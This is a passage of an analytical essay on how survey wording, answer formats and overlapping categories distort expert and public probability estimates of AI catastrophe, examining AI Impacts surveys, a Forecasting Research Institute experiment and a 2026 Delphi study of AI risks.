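The answers within each list add to exactly 100%, so a coherence check on a single list would miss the conflict, which appears only when the lists are compared. The same effect makes it risky to print the detailed partition from the previous section on a questionnaire, because thirty harmful options beside a single "none" would lead the forecaster to give harm a higher probability.

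### Sound reasoning with noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts offered a more charitable explanation in *Surprisingly Rational* (2014). They suppose that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining cases and counting how many contain the event. The counting follows probability theory, but a person misreads each case with some small probability d. The average answer is then

average answer = (1 − 2d) × underlying probability + d

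With d at 5%, the six-case forecaster's average answers would be 12.2% for C (global catastrophe), 12.2% for D (loss of control), 8.6% for "C and D" and 15.8% for "C or D". All four averages are too high, but they still satisfy inclusion-exclusion, because 12.2% + 12.2% equals 8.6% + 15.8%. The noise cancels in this identity but not in the total for a partition of more than two cases. If the forecaster judged all six cases separately, the average answers would add to 120%, even if naming the parts had no effect of its own.

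Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach the same averages without misreading. Their example is a throw at a coconut on a stick. Someone who remembers a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off, could say that every throw will succeed, but this would be rash after one try. It is more accurate to hedge by adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures:

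answer = (number of cases with the event + β) / (number of cases + 2β)

With β at 1, the estimated chance of hitting the coconut is 2/3. The estimate for hitting it and knocking it off is also 2/3, and the estimate for hitting it without knocking it off is 1/3. These two parts add to 100%, although the whole is 67%. Zhu and colleagues regard this incoherence as a trade-off for better accuracy from small samples. With 18 imagined cases and a β of 1, the average estimates are the same as with d at 5%.

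Noise can also produce a conjunction fallacy. If everyone imagines eighteen cases for each question, estimates for "C and D" will sometimes exceed those for C by chance, but not on average. If "C and D" is harder to imagine and people come up with only eight cases, its average estimate rises to 13.2%, above the 12.2% for C. Noise is a less convincing explanation when one description brings more examples to mind. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", the median estimate was 13.4. For seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, which include all the "-ing" words, it was 4.7. Zhu and colleagues attribute that gap to the ease of finding examples.

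The accounts make different predictions about the probability rules:

| Rule | Support theory | Pull towards equal shares | Noise accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome and its opposite add to 100% | Holds | Holds | Holds on average |
| A partition of three or more cases adds to 100% | Total too high if people judge the cases separately | Holds in one list; total too high if each case is a yes-or-no question | Total too high if people judge the cases separately |
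| A part is no likelier than the whole | Fails if the part brings more to mind | Can fail if the questions suggest different lists | Holds on average, unless the part is noisier |
| P(C) + P(D) = P(C and D) + P(C or D) | Can fail | Holds if all four are yes-or-no questions | Holds on average, if all four are equally noisy |

These explanations can be true together. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which extends the sampling model, produces partition dependence by adding the same number of imaginary cases to every option the question suggests. The pull toward equal probabilities is strongest when people have few other cases, real or imagined, to go on, as is surely true for AI catastrophe.

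The two noise accounts differ on conditional probabilities. Suppose the forecaster's underlying probability for "extinction given catastrophe" is 37.5%. Under the Bayesian sampler, the average answer would be about 39%. If the forecaster instead counted cases and independently misread whether each contained a catastrophe and an extinction, the average would be about 26%. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on everyday events, and the sampler fitted the average judgements better. If they are right, researchers should ask for the conditional probability directly, because dividing the forecaster's noisy answers for extinction (7.7%) and catastrophe (12.2%) would give 63%.

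### One in 20 or one in 15 million

Changing the answer format has moved estimates of extinction risk far more than any of these effects. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, includes a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, close to the 6% from the tournament's experts. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

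In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample first saw ten events with known probabilities. These included tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The medians had fallen by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

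The ratio between the nested outcomes hardly changed. AI extinction was rated two-fifths as likely as extinction overall in the percentage format, and half as likely in the other format. Both formats put AI extinction below extinction overall, so a coherence check would not favour either. The lower figures are not obviously more realistic. For comparison, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the risk of existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about 1 in a million per century.

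The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which of them mattered. Both could have, since everyday percentages mostly lie between 1% and 99%, which makes 5% feel low, and 1 in 20 looks enormous next to the odds of a lightning strike. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them when asked about them.

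Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, considers in the group's *FAQ* whether AI researchers who say 5% might also mean something far smaller. This matters because 5% is the surveys' usual median for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. She gives several reasons for doubt.

One argument is that a person who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Some people seem to answer this way. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a survey about a warning from the Center for AI Safety, the most common answer for extinction from AI was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would choose exactly zero. But the argument assumes that respondents round a tiny number they already have in mind, and they may have no number until they read the question. In the Bayesian sampler with a β of 1, someone who imagines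 eighteen futures and finds extinction in none of them answers 1/20, which is 5%. With the β of 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues estimated from how often English speakers use different words for probability, the same person would answer about 1.5%.

Grace also argues that many researchers say 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if these were failed attempts to write a minute number. This is convincing about those researchers, but it doesn't show that the median is reliable. In the public survey, the median could have collapsed even if nobody who answered above 5% had changed their answer. It would have been enough for the half who answered 5% or less to drop below 1 in 15 million.

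Her remark that the effect has appeared only once, and is extreme, is fair about its size, but her own informal polling found a format effect in the same direction. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls that asked about 570 Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They answered in a text box, on a slider or with buttons for ranges. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers, perhaps because options such as "less than 1%" made low answers seem acceptable.

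Finally, Grace argues that if the low numbers were people's considered views, researchers who had thought more about the subject would have given lower numbers. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This supports her argument less than it seems to, since people who find a risk alarming are likely to think about it more. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration provide better evidence for it. After weeks of work on the question, their median probability for existential catastrophe from AI was about 1 in 800, which is far below 5% but also far above 1 in 30 million.

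The experiment gives good reason to distrust the level of the public's estimates, but weaker reason to distrust the researchers'. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were more fluent with probabilities. A survey could test this by randomly assigning researchers to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", each with or without the rare events.

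### Designing the questionnaire

On an ordinary percentage slider, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million fall on practically the same spot. A logarithmic scale separates them by giving each factor of ten the same width. A commenter on Morris's post suggested doing this in two steps, with respondents first choosing an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. The "1 in X" format can't express probabilities between 50% and 100% if X must be a whole number, so the concerned participant who began at 65% couldn't have entered that estimate. Odds, such as 65 to 35 or 1 to 999, can express both high and very low probabilities.

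A row of ranges is a list, so people may lean towards giving each range an equal share of the probability. If the buttons run from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million, someone with no firm view may settle near 1 in 10,000. Giving respondents scales that end at different points would reveal this. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that asking untrained judges for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number does not solve the problem.

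Reference events help people see what a small number means, but they also suggest what the answer should be. Morris proposes asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as a lightning strike. The comparisons should cover the whole range, from common events to rare ones, and the starting point should vary. It takes almost no effort to show each answer in both formats, so that a person who types 5% also sees "1 in 20".

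Rotating the order of a list stops the same outcome from always coming first. It doesn't change the number of options, so researchers also need to vary the level of detail. If a random half of the sample sees "harm" and "no harm" while the other half sees the six cases, the difference between the two groups' total probabilities for harm measures the effect of the added detail.

Researchers can measure unpacking within one person by asking for the probability of the whole both before and after the parts. Someone might give 8% for a global catastrophe, then 4% for a war, 4% for a pandemic, 4% for a takeover and 2% for anything else, after being told to count each catastrophe under only one heading. The questionnaire then shows the 8% next to the total of 14% and asks for the whole again. A respondent who had forgotten about pandemics may move up to 14%, while one who had guessed too high on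 each part may stay at 8% and lower the parts. Half the sample should start with the parts, because people who have already answered 8% may be reluctant to change it.

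## Nested questions in the AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. In its question about extinction, two versions describe special cases of the outcome in a third. The surveys therefore show whether AI researchers, as a group, give a narrower outcome a lower probability. AI Impacts has published results for 2016, 2022 and 2023. It ran another survey in 2024, and Katja Grace described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they do not appear to be out yet.

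### Who answered

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses from about 4,271 people (17%). In 2023 the group added four venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses (15%). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes of work.

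Because 85% of the sample didn't reply, those who did could be unusually worried about AI. The team used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents, and found that people in industry, women and highly cited authors were less likely to reply. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, which would, if anything, lower the survey's figures, since respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those from Europe and North America. Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that the median was 5% even among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who therefore probably didn't take the survey to express alarm.

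### Three versions of the extinction question

Each respondent gave a probability for one of three things "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

- General version: "future AI advances", with no deadline.
- Control version: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", with no deadline.
- 100-year version: "future AI advances" again, but "within the next 100 years".

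The general version contains the other two. It covers any extinction caused by AI advances, including one that results from a failure to control AI and one that happens within a century. The control and 100-year versions overlap, but neither contains the other, because people could lose control of AI and go extinct in 2300, or someone could deliberately use a fully controlled AI to wipe out humanity in 2080. A coherent person can therefore give either of these two a higher probability than the other, but can't give either a higher probability than the general version.

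AI Impacts introduced the general and control versions in 2022 and added the 100-year version in 2023. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| Version, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

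The 100-year answers are in the right order, with a lower mean than the general answers and fewer people answering 10% or more. The control answers are in the wrong order, since they are higher than the general answers on every measure. They were also higher in 2022, when the general version had a median of 5% and a mean of 15.7% (149 people) and the control version had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5% (162 people).

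### Why the narrower outcome came out higher

AI Impacts noticed the problem in 2022. It called the control outcome "necessarily less probable" and suggested as the explanation either noise or the representativeness heuristic, which means judging a scenario's probability by how well it fits a familiar picture. It also noted that different people answered the two versions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have similar beliefs, and any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording.

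The medians exaggerate the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the general group's midpoint is close to the boundary between those two answers. If about 40 of its 1,321 members had answered 10% instead of 5%, its median would also have been 10%. The shares answering 10% or more were 47% and 51%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large a little less than one time in ten. If the medians were the only evidence, it would be reasonable to attribute the difference to noise.

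Other figures point to a real effect. The published standard deviations allow a test of the means, which do not jump between round numbers. In 2023 the control mean was 3.2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points, but the groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in twelve.

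The shift extended beyond people choosing between 5% and 10%. Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the general answers spanned 19 percentage points. The lower end of that span can't be above the median of 5%, so the upper end is at most 24%. The middle half of the control answers spanned 29 points, so its upper end is at least 29%. The top quarter of the control answers therefore started at least 5 points higher than the top quarter of the general answers. The spans were the same in the 2022 survey.

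The wording effect is probably larger than 3.2 points, because the general version also covers catastrophes in which people keep control of the AI and use it to destroy humanity. If respondents gave those catastrophes any probability, the mean for the general version should have been higher than the mean for the narrower one.

One explanation is that "inability to control" supplies a mechanism, which makes the outcome easier to imagine, as in the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" sounds like progress and doesn't describe how people might die. Some respondents may also have misread the control version as a conditional question. Someone who assumes a loss of control and estimates how likely it is to lead to extinction or disempowerment can reasonably give a higher number. In the six-case forecast, for example, the probability of extinction is 3% overall but 25% given a loss of control.

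The published answers are consistent with both explanations, since each would raise the control figure. A follow-up survey could distinguish them by asking for the probability that people lose control of AI, the probability that extinction or disempowerment follows if they do, and the probability that AI causes either outcome in some other way. These three answers would determine the general figure, and nobody would have to guess whether the question included the chance of losing control or assumed that control had been lost.

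### The argument for "at least 5%"

Some critics noticed that only a few hundred people had answered a particular version of the extinction question, and concluded that hardly anyone had answered the question in any form. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that about 95% of respondents answered some version. She combines the versions by arguing that if some people give at least 5% to extinction or disempowerment at any time, others to the same outcome within a century, and others to a more specific version, then the whole group must think the overall risk is at least 5%.

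The step from three medians to one is sound, because a median of 5% or more means that at least half of a group answered 5% or more, and if that is true of each group, it is true of all three combined. The argument also assumes that people who gave 5% to a narrow version of the question would have given at least 5% to the general one. Coherent people would, but the answers about loss of control are evidence that researchers don't reliably do so. Someone who said 5% after reading about a loss of control might have said 2% to the general question.

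The argument holds once the control group is left out. The other two groups have 1,976 members in total, their answers are in the right order, and both medians are 5%. The general version is enough by itself, since 1,321 randomly chosen respondents were asked for exactly the probability in Grace's conclusion. The variants show that the 5% median holds under small changes of wording, but not whether it would hold under a different answer format, such as "1 in X", because respondents entered percentages in all of them.

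### The question with five categories

Everyone who took the survey also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that HLMI will exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity.

| Effect | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
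|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 10% | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 26% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 17% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The median for "extremely bad" was also 5% in 2016. It was 2% in a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which used a similar question but a different definition of HLMI.

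Across all three versions of the extinction question, the 2023 mean was about 16.6%, nearly twice the 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. The survey gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the extinction figure should be no higher. The same people answered both questions, so random differences between groups can't explain the gap, and at least some respondents must have given extinction a higher probability than "extremely bad". Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions "mostly consistent" and close to those for "extremely bad". They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" probability is therefore extinction or something equally severe, but only the medians support this.

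Some respondents may still have been coherent. A person could expect AI to cause extinction before it reaches the level of HLMI, or could regard permanent disempowerment as bad on balance rather than extremely bad. The two bad categories together have a mean of 27%, which leaves enough room for the second possibility. The answer format probably matters too, because an equal split gives each option 20% in a list of five but 50% in a yes-or-no question. If everyone gave a quarter of the weight to the equal split and the rest to a real belief of about 5.3%, the means would be 9% and 16.5%, almost exactly the survey's figures. This could be true of only some respondents, however, because it implies an answer of at least 12.5% to the extinction question, and more than half answered lower.

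The gap also widened between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. If researchers had become less worried, both should have fallen. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of some questions between the surveys, which might have contributed. The anonymized answers are public, so an analyst could count the respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than both bad categories combined, an inconsistency that would be much harder to excuse.

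### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

The largest conflict in the surveys concerns dates. AI Impacts asked most respondents when HLMI would be feasible, and asked others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50% probability.

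| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the surveyed researchers put it two or three generations later. *Thousands of AI Authors* calls this surprising and says its authors don't know the reason.

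The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. This would bring the hardest cases to mind, whereas "every task" is abstract enough that respondents could overlook them. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

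Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the possibility of such a disruption might explain some of the gap. The full-automation forecast reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and linear interpolation gives about 15% in 2047, when HLMI reaches 50%. The two forecasts are coherent only if the chance of no disruption, multiplied by 50%, is at most 15%. Respondents would therefore have to put the chance of a major disruption to science by 2047 at about 70% or more, and nothing else in the survey suggests that they do.

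*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how analysts turn the survey answers into dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, so for them any date after 2073 is an extrapolation, including 2116. A different curve could move the 2116 date by decades, but it would be less likely to close the gap in 2047, which lies within the range that people answered directly.

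Forecasts depend even on whether the question fixes the years or the probabilities. Answers from people asked for the probability of HLMI by given years implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while answers from people asked for the year matching each given probability implied 17 years. Grace and colleagues weight the two equally because they don't know which is more accurate.

Some individuals also gave incoherent answers to the timeline questions. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one answer in which the probability of reaching a milestone fell as the deadline moved later. A few dozen people also gave three probabilities that added to 100%, apparently because they treated the three cumulative deadlines as a partition. Grace and colleagues removed all the falling answers, but removed those adding to 100% only if the same person had also given a falling one. They could not clean the extinction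 answers this way because each person gave only one.

Misquoting a definition can also create or remove a conflict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the gap of more than 69 years as a framing effect, but describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts uses a much stricter definition, which requires machines to outperform human workers at every task. Under the weaker definition, the forecasts would not conflict, because machines could match a typical worker in most professions long before they surpassed everyone in all of them.

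### The dispute over framing

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many questions framed AI in terms of existential risk, and that respondents had to assume in some of them that HLMI would be built. The article also connected the survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to human existence. Critics of that focus say it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

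Dietterich is right about the assumption in the five-category question. The 5% for "extremely bad" is conditional on HLMI existing, so someone who gives that answer but sees only a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist is committed to just a 2.5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. The three versions of the extinction question don't contain this assumption, and their means were higher. However, they came near the end of the survey, so respondents who had already imagined HLMI for several questions may have kept assuming it would exist.

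Grace later answered the broader charge in an FAQ. Half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Very few people dropped out, which suggests that the questions did not drive away those who found them alarmist. She also argues that the survey was worth doing even if the forecasts are unreliable, because people had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk.

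Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?", which doesn't mention extinction. A small fraction expressed existential fears, while nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The response rate was only 4%. The result need not conflict with a 5% median for extinction in the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misuse, which is already happening. An open question measures what comes to mind first, which may not include extinction unless the question mentions it, as the AI Impacts questions do.

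Much of the public argument has been about extinction alone, which none of the three versions measures. IFLScience quoted the full wording but ran it under a headline about AI destroying humanity. It also reported the 5% as the mean, when the mean was 16.2%. The shortening began with AI Impacts itself, whose *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists all three versions under the heading "Human extinction".

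Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how the probability divides between extinction and disempowerment. She sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for the smaller share, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things.

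## Surveys that rate overlapping AI risks one by one

AI Impacts asked each person about one version of one outcome. Governments and companies often want many dangers ranked, so other researchers give experts a list and ask for the probability of each item. If the items overlap, the same catastrophe can raise several of the answers, and the overall risk can't be calculated from those answers alone.

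The main recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 categories of AI risk. Researchers from the University of Queensland and the MIT FutureTech research group ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's ratings and reasons between rounds, and can change their answers.

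### What the experts rated

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each category, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual" (no new measures against AI risks) and once for "pragmatic mitigations" (cost-effective efforts by governments and organizations).

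The levels apply to ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or an "authoritarian lock-in". MIT FutureTech told experts who expected several types of harm to use the highest level that applied. The five levels therefore form a partition within each category, but no such rule connects different categories.

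Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. With mitigations, it was still at least 5% for all 24. The table shows the main published figures. The business-as-usual figures for environmental harm and governance failure come from the trade publication PPC Land.

| Category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
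| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% | At least 5% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | At least 10% | 11% |

The finding about all 24 categories is weaker than it looks. The survey listed five levels of harm, so an even split would put 20% on each. Someone whose answer was one quarter even split and three quarters their own belief would put 5% on a catastrophe they thought impossible. One expert wrote that the risk to the welfare of AI systems was more than 99.999% likely to be "nothing", yet the mean probability of catastrophe for that category also passed 5%. Saeri and colleagues left the category out of their charts because the harm scale had no place for harm to AI systems.

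### The probability of at least one catastrophe

At the minimum values, 18 categories at 10% and six at 5% add to 210%. Probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add to more than 100%, so anyone who holds these figures must give some chance to two or more categories reaching the catastrophic level together. The total also implies that, on average, 2.1 of the 24 categories would reach that level.

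If the categories were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 × 0.95^6 = 1 − 0.150 × 0.735 = 89%

If the categories overlapped completely, a catastrophe in any other category would happen only alongside one from dangerous capabilities, and the probability of at least one would be 21.5%, the largest single figure. Each catastrophic outcome would then involve about ten or more categories on average, since 2.1 divided by 0.215 is 9.8.

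The next table replaces the minimum values with the published figures where they exist.

| Overlap between categories | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21.5% | 12% |
| Only by chance (independence) | 94% | 81% |
| As little as possible | 100% | 100% |

The overlap also affects how much the mitigations appear to reduce the overall risk. The reduction is nearly half if the overlap is complete, but only about a seventh if the categories are independent.

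The risks are unlikely to be independent, because rapid AI progress under weak regulation would make most of them worse at once. Suppose those conditions have a 30% chance of occurring, that under them each of the 18 larger risks independently has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe, and that there is no danger otherwise. Each risk then has a 10% probability overall, as in the study, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is 30%. If the 18 risks were fully independent, each with the same 10% probability, it would be 85%.

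Disagreement between experts also lowers the average probability that at least one risk occurs. If one expert gives 1% to each of the 18 risks and another gives 19%, the mean for each risk is again 10%. Even if both consider the risks independent, the first expert's estimates imply a 16.5% chance of at least one and the second's imply 97.7%, for an average of 57%. Applying the formula to the group's means overstates this average.

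Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that they didn't ask the experts for the overall probability of catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that at least one catastrophe is likely. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) repeats the warning and says not to combine the figures into one. The study doesn't establish whether the overall probability is 30% or 90%, but it does imply a minimum, because anyone who accepts a 21.5% probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities must accept at least that probability of one or more catastrophes overall.

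The team has published its data, and the individual answers could raise this minimum. If one expert gives 30% to weapons and 10% to power centralization, and another gives the reverse, both categories have a mean of 20%. But each expert's answers imply a probability of at least 30% that one or the other occurs.

According to MIT News, an Axios article gave a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from AI-enabled weapons, both with mitigations. The word "another" suggests adding the two to get 24%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 24% only if the two never happen together, and it falls to 12% if they always do.

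### One event in several categories

Suppose two companies are racing to release a model, one skips its safety tests, and a terrorist group uses the model to design a pathogen that kills two million people. The deaths belong under "weapons and cyberattacks", which includes biological weapons, and under "competitive dynamics", which the study defines as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Two more categories apply because the model had dangerous capabilities and regulators failed to stop its release.

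The four categories describe different stages of one causal chain: a race, a lack of oversight, an ability and an attack. An expert who gave this story a 10% probability and expected no other catastrophe could therefore answer 10% for each category. Adding the answers would give 40%, and treating them as independent would give 34%, although the expert's probability of a catastrophe is 10%.

Saeri and colleagues recognize part of the problem, noting that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly falls under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They add that the list's creators placed each risk under its most relevant heading without treating the headings as mutually exclusive. But in their supplementary material, they describe the list as designed to be mutually exclusive and say this was important because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks.

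The experts' written comments show double counting. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, such as races and unsafe deployment, and used autonomous weapons as the example. Another revised their ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that many severe scenarios could be traced back to them. Experts cited losses from scams under both "false information" and "fraud and scams" to argue that the catastrophic threshold had already been passed.

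Other experts tried to avoid counting the same harm twice. One gave lack of transparency a low rating because other categories covered its consequences, and another called interactions between AI systems "more a catalyst of other risks". The published means combine ratings from both approaches, so a category may have a low mean because experts thought it was harmless or because they counted its harms under other categories.

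### Losses that have already happened

Several comments gave the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion a year, presumably because the commenters spread $100 billion over five years. On that reading, ongoing losses can count as a catastrophe without a single disastrous event. One expert thought that cyberattacks involving AI already caused more damage than this, and another thought the same of AI-assisted scams. If a tenth of the experts were certain that the threshold would be passed and the rest gave it a 10% chance, the mean would be 19%, close to the published figure for weapons and cyberattacks.

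The scale was also hard to use in other ways. Saeri and colleagues raised the lower limit for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, and one expert asked where to put a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. The same expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

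It is also unclear how much of a loss AI has to cause for the loss to count. When Slattery (2026) announced the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered losses from all causes. If they barely changed, the experts might be attributing familiar dangers to AI because it is becoming part of everything. A survey could test this by asking a random half of the experts about cyberattacks of any kind.

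News reports tend to mention only the deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". The study has no separate probability for a million deaths, because an expert could choose the top level of harm based on financial, privacy or political harm alone.

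### A lower figure for a milder event

Another expert panel in 2026 put 62% on an AI-driven event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. That death toll is 20,000 times smaller than the Delphi study's, and the deadline is 20 years later, so the panel's figure ought to be higher. A Delphi total of 21.5% would fit with it, while 89% appears to contradict it. This might seem to show that the categories overlap heavily, but other differences could also explain the gap:

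- The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If 62% is a median, it is much less sensitive to them.
- The panel forecast a single event, while Delphi experts could add up many small losses over five years.
- The Delphi scale includes intangible harms, such as a global loss of privacy, that need not kill anyone or cost $100 billion.
- Business as usual assumes no new measures against AI risk. An ordinary forecast allows for the chance that governments act.
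- The two groups consisted of different people, and many of the Delphi experts specialize in AI risk.

One person could believe both 89% and 62% if at least 27 percentage points of the 89% came from harms outside the panel's definition, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish how much the categories overlap.

Saeri and colleagues say that their aggregate figures agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak check for probabilities of this size, because anything from 1.5% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 15%.

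### Is 10% intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing dam-safety guidelines from two US agencies. In MIT Sloan's announcement, FutureTech's director, Neil Thompson, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, and a regulator would be very unlikely to accept a dam with a 2% annual chance of killing a million people.

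The comparison works less well for the rest of the scale. Unlike a dam, "governance failure" has no owner, no location, no known way of failing and no record of similar cases to help estimate its risk. Scam losses of $20 billion a year would be a serious problem, but a limit designed for mass death is no basis for calling them intolerable.

Applying the threshold to each category also makes the result depend on how finely the list is divided. If "weapons and cyberattacks" were split into two categories, each might fall below 10%, although the danger would be the same. Merging two categories at 6% could create one above the threshold. Sampling error matters too, because the 95% interval for false information, 8.9% to 18.1%, includes 10%. The team calls 10% a "descriptive reference level" and says that small changes to the scale could move categories across it.

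A limit on tolerable risk should apply to the total, which makes the authors' conclusion stronger than their count of 18 categories suggests. Even if the categories overlap completely, the total is at least 21.5% under business as usual and at least 12% with mitigations. Someone who trusts these estimates and accepts the limit should therefore find the overall risk intolerable in both scenarios. The estimates are the weak point because they combine different kinds of harm and come from people who, as the authors acknowledge, may be more worried than other experts.

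### Two surveys from 2021

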